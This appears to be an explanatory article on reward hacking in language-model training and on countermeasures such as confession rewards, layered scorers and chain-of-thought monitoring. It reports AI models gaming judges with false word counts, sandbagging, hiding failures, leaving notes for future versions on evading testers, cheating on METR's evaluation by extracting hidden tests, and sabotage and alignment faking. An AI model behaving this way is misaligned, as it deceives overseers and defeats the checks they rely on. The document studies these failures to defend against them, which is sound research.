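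Rewarding distant outcomes also gives a policy more room for gaming. An adviser rewarded for how satisfied users are after a month might learn to lower their expectations at the start. To discourage a policy from using one step to set up an exploit several steps later, *MONA* (2025) trains it on each step's immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much that step will help in future. The policy gets no credit for what later happens. This method relies on the kind of foresight that Liang and colleagues distrust. The policy may still game a single step, but *MONA* argues that this is easier to correct than a plan spread over many steps. Hindsight about one conversation and one purchase lies between rewarding distant outcomes and *MONA*'s approach, because it leaves little room for a long plan.

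### Harm that the user never notices

A later rating helps most when a good first impression fades. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought an emotional relationship with users and chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but this benefit shrank over repeated sessions and brought no lasting improvement in psychological or social health. They would have scored higher in a rating taken at the first session, but would have lost most of that advantage in a later one.

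Developers could instead ask raters to think about the long term. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared the responses people chose with short-term goals in mind to those they chose with long-term goals in mind, and its results suggest that current models serve short-term goals better. Developers learn something new about what people want this way, but the raters are still predicting how the advice will turn out. *Position* (2026) calls for rewards based on the outcomes themselves, such as less regret and steady progress towards a user's goals.

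Regret depends on the user finding out that something went wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Approval was above average in conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. It was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, which often included expressions of regret. But approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

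These ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated other replies. A reward model also may not fully reproduce the preference. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among up to 32 responses to prompts designed to elicit such behaviour, the share of harmful responses changed little.

Still, hindsight feedback is limited because people can hold a false belief without regretting the choice it led to. Someone who bought the $950 dishwasher could use it happily for ten years without discovering that the $770 one would have been good enough. If asked again later, they would give another high rating, unless somebody also showed them the information the chatbot had about the alternatives.

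## Rewarding honest self-reports separately

The chatbot that recommended the $950 dishwasher had the cheaper one's features in its context. A policy that summarises a report without opening the file has a record of what it opened. Outside scorers often lack this information, so a developer might ask the policy for it. But training that rewards the policy for looking good can also reward a false answer.

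OpenAI's method of *confessions* tries to remove that incentive. After the main answer, the model writes a second output about whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards that output only for honesty.

### Two outputs and two rewards

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual scorers judge the answer on correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and so on.
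2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a report on that answer.
3. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions that applied, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy.
5. Training applies this score to the report only. An admission can neither lower nor raise the answer's reward.

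To see why the last step matters, suppose the policy has already written the invented summary of the forty-page report, which scored 8 while the careful summary scored 6. One developer uses a single reward for the whole rollout and subtracts 3 points if the policy admits that it invented the summary. Another gives the self-report its own reward, which is 1 if a judge accepts it as honest and 0 otherwise. Assume the judge accepts a true admission 90 per cent of the time and a false denial 50 per cent of the time.

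| Report on the invented summary | Single reward, with a fine for admissions | Separate rewards: answer | Separate rewards: report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission that the model read only the title | 5 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Claim that the model read all forty pages | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |

With the fine, concealment earns 3 points more than honesty. The fine doesn't deter invention either, because an invented summary followed by a denial still earns 8 points. The first developer could add a bonus for reports that the judge accepts, but it would have to exceed 7.5 points to outweigh the fine, because the two acceptance rates differ by only 0.4. With separate rewards, honesty raises the report's reward without lowering the answer's reward.

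In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare rewarding honest self-reports separately to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving. The separation is imperfect because the same parameters produce both the answer and the self-report, so training one may change the other.

### Why honest reports may be easier to judge

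The judge of the reports is also a learned model, so the policy could learn to game it. Barak and colleagues accept this, but argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the report's reward. In their example, an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, and a hack has a 50 per cent chance. Training on the answer's reward therefore favours the hack. The judge of the report might also accept a false denial half the time, but admitting the hack earns more reward on average if the judge accepts admissions more often than that.

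An admission is easier to check than a denial because it directs the judge to the evidence, such as the line of code that returns the expected test result. To check a denial, the judge has to search the whole answer for possible faults. Blatant, deliberate hacks should be the easiest to demonstrate.

This argument applies only to bad answers. If the answer is good, the honest report is that it followed every instruction, which is about as hard to check as the answer itself. A judge that accepted admissions too readily would also reward false ones, so tests of the method need to count both missed faults and false admissions.

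The report may also contain information that no outside judge could supply, because the model writing it still has access to its internal activations from the main answer, including reasoning it never put into words. Barak and colleagues don't know how much this helps. They propose testing whether models report more accurately on their own answers than on other models' answers.

### A weak judge for both outputs

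OpenAI tested the argument by training a model against a judge that was bad at counting words. The tasks set a length for each sentence. One asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write the required number in brackets after each sentence, regardless of its real length. In the published English version of the letter, the sentences labelled 12, 18 and 12 have 11, 19 and 20 words.

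The judge accepted such answers more often as training went on, so it became worse at recognising failures. The same weak judge scored the reports, but these became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly all its failures to meet the word counts. In its report on the chef's letter, it said that it had described the sport as asked but had not met the word counts, despite the labels.

The model admitted nearly all its failures, and its reports were also highly accurate when it had met the word counts, so it wasn't simply reporting failure every time. The reports were also more accurate than the judge's verdicts on the answers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a judge too weak to score the work can still score an account of it well enough. Word counts are a favourable case, though, because anyone who doubts a report can check it by counting the words in each sentence.

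### Results on other kinds of misbehaviour

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these reports, then tested it on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from those used in training. On average, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4 per cent of cases. This is a share of all responses, including good ones, so the share of misbehaviour that went unadmitted depends on how often the model misbehaved. At the same 4.4 per cent rate, a model that misbehaved in 20 per cent of its responses would have concealed or overlooked 22 per cent of its misbehaviour, compared with about 7 per cent for one that misbehaved in 60 per cent.

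The average also conceals differences between tests. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news article about the research, there were 12 evaluations, which covered following instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safety rules, factual accuracy and an impossible programming task. In 11 of them, the model admitted its misbehaviour at least half the time. The article gives these combined results for five evaluations of hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact:

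| What the answer contained | Model admitted a hallucination | Model did not admit one |
|---|---|---|
| A hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| No hallucination | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The figures add up to 95.3 per cent, and the article doesn't account for the rest. The model reported a hallucination in 93 per cent of the answers that contained one, but also in about a fifth of the answers that didn't. A developer who discarded every answer with such a report would therefore lose many answers without hallucinations.

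In 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's reports before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, since most of the earlier reports were correct. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often stated that the misbehaviour had made it fail a particular objective, whereas before training it had often said it was unsure.

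Results became worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. The prompt said that a model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so in order to be deployed. In an online discussion of these results, Barak, Wu and colleagues agreed that the reports are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it. Finding out why usually requires an experiment, such as running the same test without the threat.

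### Better honesty or better reports?

It is hard to tell how much the training adds to simply asking the model what it did, an objection a researcher at Anthropic raised soon after the method appeared. GPT-5 Thinking already reported its faults fairly well without special training. OpenAI's researchers examined inaccurate reports the model wrote before and after training and found no deliberate omissions in either set. If the model wasn't lying before the training, the training may have made its reports more thorough rather than more honest.

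OpenAI's researchers replied that the improvement didn't come only from satisfying the training judge, because that judge had a general instruction to score the report's accuracy, while the evaluation judge looked for an admission of one specific kind of misbehaviour. They accepted that thoroughness might explain the gain, but didn't rule out greater honesty. They also noticed that the training judge tended to prefer longer reports. A longer report is more likely to mention any given fault, including one that never happened, and false admissions rose slightly on some tests.

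The word-count experiment seems to be better evidence, since the model was learning to deceive a judge at the time. But it had no comparison run in which the model learned the task without any training on reports, and only such a run could show whether admissions would rise without that training. OpenAI's researchers expected them to stay at their starting level. The Anthropic researcher thought they might rise anyway, because a model that has learned a trick may be better at recognising it.

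A fairer test of honesty would start with models that lie when asked. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used five such settings, including one with a model trained to follow a secret instruction and deny having one. Training on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 per cent, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 per cent. Training the model to adopt a separate honest personality worked less well than these simpler methods. This counts against the idea that a model needs a special mode for honesty, although the paper used fine-tuning on examples, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning with separate rewards.

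Asking also detected lies almost as well as the best trained method. When a model from one of these settings classified its own earlier statements, it ranked a lie as more suspicious than a truthful statement 82 per cent of the time on average, compared with 88 per cent for the best trained method. More recent work published by Anthropic also describes cases in which specially trained lie detectors barely outperformed models that were only prompted.

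*Spilling the Beans* (2025) gives more encouraging evidence that honesty can carry over between tasks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. They then gave it hidden objectives in unrelated tasks, using prompts that pressured it to conceal them. When questioned, the model tended to reveal those objectives. However, the training did not reward a separate report, so the result is better evidence for training models to admit mistakes than for rewarding honest reports separately.

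Tests with real concealment have become more important since then. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions during training on how its future versions could hide mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. GPT-5 Thinking's reports contained no deliberate omissions, but those of a model like Sol might.

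### Faults that the model doesn't recognise

Even an honest model can report only the faults it recognises. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed faults in its tests to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. If a policy reads all forty pages but misreads a table, it will probably report that the summary is accurate.

An independent replication with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, suggests that checking one's own work is a large part of the problem. The replication used the word-count task, but the model never found the labelling trick by itself, so the prompt told it to put a word count after each sentence. The model usually wrote the requested number instead of the real one. Over 100 training steps, its reports became more accurate, although 81 to 95 per cent of its answers still contained false labels.

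Several models without this training also gave inaccurate reports on the task. Prompting the models to number every word before writing the report eliminated most of the errors. The larger models were more likely to count without being prompted.

The replication also tested whether prompts could make the trained model hide its failures. Mentioning a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warning that failures would lower a score, didn't make the reports less honest. But when the prompt told the model to always claim full compliance, it reported only about 3 per cent of its failures. The replication supports part of OpenAI's finding, but it doesn't show that a weak judge is enough, because a program that counted words, rather than a judge, determined which reports were accurate and should be rewarded.

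How often models recognise their own gaming probably varies with the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs that two judges had both classed as reward hacking. The agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid in 59 per cent of these runs, but in 43 per cent it identified the shortcut and presented it as a success. Such an agent might describe the shortcut accurately in a report and still claim to have followed its instructions. Asking the agent to list the task's unstated requirements first could help, if it realises that avoiding the shortcut is one of them.

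### Faults that the judge can't see

An honest report may also earn less reward than an incomplete one if the fault is too subtle for the judge. In the discussion with Barak and colleagues, one critic imagined a model that had tampered with a measurement and could either disclose this or mention only some minor faults. Suppose the judge has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the tampering without help and a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation. If an accepted report earns 1 point, disclosure earns 0.95 on average and the list of minor faults earns 0.999.

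The critic suggested a bonus based on the seriousness of the worst fault that the model accurately reports. In this example, any bonus above about 0.05 points would make disclosure score higher than concealment. If the judge understood the explanation only 20 per cent of the time, the bonus would have to be about 4 points, and a bonus that large could encourage the model to exaggerate.

Barak and colleagues replied that they were exploring ways to give the judge more computing power than the policy, along with a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or difficult judgement call. They also argued that honesty is the safer choice because a model can't be sure which omissions the judge will miss. This argument seems right for obvious hacks, but it is weaker for a model that can predict what the judge would find by reading the answer, because repeating those findings earns at least as much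 as telling the truth.

### Using the reports without punishing honesty

Confessions reveal gaming but don't discourage it. The invented summary still scores 8 even if the model admits every invention afterwards, so training makes such summaries more likely. In the word-count experiment, the model became more honest about its false labels while it was learning to use them.

A developer can still use the admissions to find and repair training tasks that contain loopholes and, after release, to identify answers that need checking before anyone relies on them. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to flag their own misbehaviour as it happened, and found that less of it went undetected than when a separate model monitored the agents.

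During training, the developer could also use the reports to choose answers for an *audit*, a costlier and more reliable check, but this can penalise honesty again. Suppose the developer audits every answer with an admission and 10 per cent of the others, and sets the reward to zero for any invented summary. An invented summary then gets 0 if the model admits the invention and 7.2 on average if it doesn't. Even with a separate reward for the report, training now favours answers whose faults the report will miss. Barak and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a model adds text to its answer that misleads its own report, and they don't yet know how to prevent it.

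To avoid this, the developer can use audits prompted by admissions only to study the hacks, then build a detector that checks every rollout, whether or not the model admitted anything. For audits that do affect the answer's reward, the developer can select rollouts at random, so that an admission doesn't change the chance of being checked. In this example, random audits would have to cover more than a quarter of the summaries before the model got less reward, on average, for inventing a summary than for reading the report.

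## Several layers together in large training runs

Large training runs combine several layers because no single scorer suits arithmetic, software and short stories. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published accounts of the rewards used to train their Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen models. These describe which signal covers which kind of task but give little evidence of how much gaming each prevents.

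### Moonshot's scorers

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes these scorers:

| Kind of task | What scores the rollout |
|---|---|
| Maths, science and logic | A check against a known answer |
| Programming | Tests that run the code |
| Detailed instructions | A program for requirements such as length, a language model judge for subtler ones, and a *hack check* for false claims of compliance |
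| Faithfulness to sources | A judge that looks for factual claims with no support in the context |
| Resisting harmful requests | A judge with a rubric for the task, which gives a pass or a fail |
| Creative writing and open questions | The model itself, which compares pairs of responses using several rubrics |

Training compares each rollout only with others for the same request, so it never compares a program's test result with a story's rubric score. The range of each scorer still matters because Moonshot's method, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A scorer with a range of 0 to 10 would therefore change the policy far more than one with a range of 0 to 1.

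The faithfulness judge is the layer most relevant to hidden effort. If the policy summarised the forty-page report without opening it, the context would contain none of the report's text, so the judge could flag every invented finding. A vague summary with few factual claims might still pass. The hack check covers a different kind of bluff, such as the false word counts in OpenAI's experiment with confessions.

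Self-judgement on open questions is riskier, since Rentschler and Roberts found that accuracy eventually collapsed when a model acted as its own judge. Moonshot wrote some of its rubrics to prevent reward hacking. It also keeps training the judge on rollouts from tasks with checkable answers, and claims that this improves the judge's performance on subjective tasks. Rentschler and Roberts found that a few true answers kept a judge useful, but those answers were to the same kind of problem the judge was scoring, so a judge that gets better at marking maths may not get better at recognising a flattering essay.

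Two restraints apply more widely. Training cuts off responses that exceed a token budget and penalises them. It also limits how far each update moves the policy, by minimising the average of

(r − r̄ − τ log(π / π_old))²

where r is a response's reward, r̄ is its group's average, π is the response's new probability, π_old is its probability under the policy that produced the rollouts, and τ sets the strength of the limit. The expression is zero when the new probability is the old one multiplied by e^((r − r̄)/τ). With τ at 1, a response one point above average becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

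This resembles the optimum under a KL penalty, except that each new policy is compared with the previous policy instead of a fixed reference policy, so the limit resets each round. A rare exploit that kept a one-point lead for ten rounds could become about 22,000 times as likely.

Moonshot's account of K2's reinforcement learning gives no results with any of the scorers removed. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding model-based judges to checkable rewards for coding and search agents, and using several alternative rubrics to make gaming harder. It tests one layer separately, but that layer controls output length.

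The layer, called Toggle, switches the token budget on and off during training. While the budget is on, a correct response that exceeds it loses its reward only if the policy already solves that problem often enough. Suppose the required success rate is 50 per cent and the budget is 3,000 tokens. A correct solution of 5,000 tokens gets no reward if six of the group's eight attempts succeed, but keeps its full reward if only three do.

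Moonshot introduced the alternation because models trained under rigid budgets had failed to use extra tokens on hard problems. Toggle cut the output length of an earlier Kimi model by 25 to 30 per cent, with negligible effect on performance. The experiment shows that a developer can measure a layer's effect in a large model, but Moonshot published no such measurement for the hack check or the rubrics.

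### DeepSeek's specialists

DeepSeek has changed its approach to work that rules can't check. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checks alongside a learned reward model. As a precaution against hacking, that model's training data included the reasoning behind each judgement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and tests for easily verified tasks, but replaces the reward model that output a single number with a *generative reward model*, which reasons about a rollout using a rubric.

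The policy itself serves as this judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring highly robust and needs few human annotations, but its description of the method includes no comparison with the older kind of reward model. When an error in an answer comes from a gap in the policy's knowledge, the policy may also miss that error as a judge.

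DeepSeek also merges its signals differently. It trains a separate specialist in each domain, with rewards suited to that domain, and then trains one final model to imitate them all. The final model writes its own responses, and training minimises

w₁ × KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ × KL(π ‖ π₂) + …

where π is the final model, π₁, π₂ and so on are the specialists, and each weight reflects a specialist's importance. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists. This stage replaced one in which earlier models had trained on a mixture of rewards.

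The final model can't find new exploits of the reward during this stage, because the stage uses no reward, but it can inherit exploits from the specialists it imitates. If the programming specialist used a loophole in 40 per cent of its responses, imitation would pull the final model towards the same rate. Separate specialists might at least make the source of a bad habit easier to find.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a useful option between rules and a reward model that has no reference answer. For some of its more than 20 kinds of task, a language model scores each response against a reference answer. This avoids rejecting correct answers for being in the wrong format, and gives the model information it might otherwise lack.

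### Cheating by a frontier model

These recipes don't reveal how much gaming survives in the finished models. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. The result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated:

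| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

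This is good evidence that gaming persists in frontier models, but it doesn't show which layers OpenAI used in training or which failed. The cheating also occurred in an evaluation, and METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often it happens.

### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

Gaming the reward in training can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about possible hacks, through extra training documents or prompts, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training runs. The model learned to hack. It also began to sabotage code, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to accept its developer's aims, although the training had not directly rewarded these other behaviours.

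Ordinary safety training on chat-style requests made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved as an agent. In recipes that assign a scorer to each kind of task, a safety judge that reads only chat responses may therefore have little effect on a coding agent.

Three remedies worked:

- **Preventing the hacking.** A model that never learned to hack didn't develop the wider misbehaviour.
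- **More varied safety training.** Requests that went beyond ordinary chat made good behaviour carry over to more situations.
- **Inoculation prompting.** Prompts that presented hacking as acceptable during training stopped it from spreading to other behaviour, even though the model still learned to hack.

Reward layers can help with the first remedy. A developer can subtract a penalty for detected hacks, or add a preference model's score to the test result. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, a hack always passes and an honest attempt passes 35 per cent of the time. The hack then earns 0.65 points more on average. If the preference model scores honest code 0.5 points higher than hacks on average, its score needs a weight above 1.3 for honest attempts to earn more overall.

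As with a penalty, no weight would work if the preference model couldn't tell hacks from honest attempts, for instance because it saw only the policy's final message. If it favoured false claims of success, a heavier weight would increase the reward for hacking. Penalties worked well with Khalifa and colleagues' near-perfect detector but often failed with Wong and colleagues' more realistic ones. The KL penalties in the UK AI Security Institute's replication usually failed to prevent hacking.

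### What a policy learns before it hacks often

A policy may have learned a good deal about its reward by the time hacking is common enough to penalise. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) examined this earlier stage in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set, and the true reward was the share it passed in a complete set. Three loopholes let a program pass the incomplete tests without solving the problem.

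Beigi and colleagues tracked three abilities, which they call PRIME: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and identifying how to exploit any difference between the two. To measure these abilities, they questioned the policy about a fixed set of programs throughout training. They also examined its activations and written reasoning.

| Ability | First clear in activations | First clear in answers to questions |
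|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | Step 22 | Step 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | Step 43 | Step 47 |
| Identifying an exploit | Step 96 | Step 103 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164, when the hack rate reached 25 per cent and stayed there for a second evaluation. The hack rate eventually approached 65 per cent. The share of the complete tests passed peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12.

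The policy occasionally hacked before it could reliably explain how. In one example from step 40, it submitted a hack and described it as a correct solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that the same hack didn't solve the problem but submitted it because it would pass the tests. Some of the reasoning about exploits may therefore have come from hacks that training had already rewarded, so that reasoning didn't necessarily start the hacking.

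The measurements could still give a useful warning of later hacking. Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of hacked programs on which the policy clearly showed all three. Checkpoints with high scores and hack rates below 5 per cent reached an average hack rate of 37 per cent within 20 steps. Checkpoints with low scores reached only 25 per cent, even though they were already hacking 15 to 30 per cent of the time. Written reasoning alone was less informative, because it omitted about a third of the exploit knowledge that direct questions revealed.

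### What remains after the reward is repaired

Beigi and colleagues then copied the policy at about step 180, when its hack rate was 40 per cent and the combined score was 0.74, and continued training the copies with different rewards.

| Reward after step 180 | Hack rate | Combined score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The same flawed tests | Rose towards 65% | 0.78 |
| The true reward | Fell to 3% | 0.71 |
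| Random numbers | 4–7% | About 0.15 |

The true reward almost eliminated hacking, and most of the drop took 20 steps. But the policy could still recognise and explain hacks. When the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, the hack rate took 22 steps to reach 25 per cent, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who removed an effective layer late in training could therefore lose its benefit quickly.

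Leftover hacking, rather than the combined score, may explain this fast return. A policy that still hacks 3 per cent of the time has about a 22 per cent chance of producing at least one hack in a group of eight rollouts, so training has examples to reinforce straight away. An untrained policy has to discover the hack first. Recognising a hack isn't a fault in itself, because a careful programmer needs the same knowledge to write better tests.

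Other copies were trained on tests with two of the three known loopholes closed. Hacking moved to the remaining loophole, which the policy used in 49 to 61 per cent of rollouts after 60 steps, depending on which one was left. Hacking was therefore more common than it had been at the switch.

To test cause more directly, the researchers removed the activation patterns associated with the three abilities. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while programming accuracy in a setting without the tests fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. However, more programs then failed the flawed tests in the ordinary way, so Beigi and colleagues don't present the removal as a ready fix.

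The combined score also rose about 45 steps before the policy began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. This fits the spread that MacDiarmid and colleagues observed, but it is only a correlation across checkpoints. All these experiments used program tests with known loopholes, and training with a learned reward model might have different effects.

### Measures kept out of the reward

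Rewarding a model for passing a detector can teach it to evade the detector instead of behaving better. Developers therefore have reason to keep some measures out of the reward and use them only to monitor training. One thing they can monitor this way is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions there.

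This separation can fail by accident. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, some of the models that scored rollouts for recent OpenAI systems had access to the chains of thought. Anthropic has made the same mistake. Redwood examined OpenAI's evidence that the mistake hadn't made its models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agreed with the analysis. A safer design would remove the reasoning before a rollout reaches any scorer that affects the reward.

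A held-out judge should also come from a different model family than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training lowered scores on physicians' criteria by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, but by only 8.2 points when the judge came from the same family as the training reward.

Keeping a measure out of the reward gives up a possible training signal, and it doesn't make the measure completely independent of training. If developers repeatedly change the training until a monitor stops detecting problems, they still select for models that the monitor doesn't flag. This selection is much weaker than a reward on every rollout, but it can add up over many versions.

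METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because such a model might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks a standard pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
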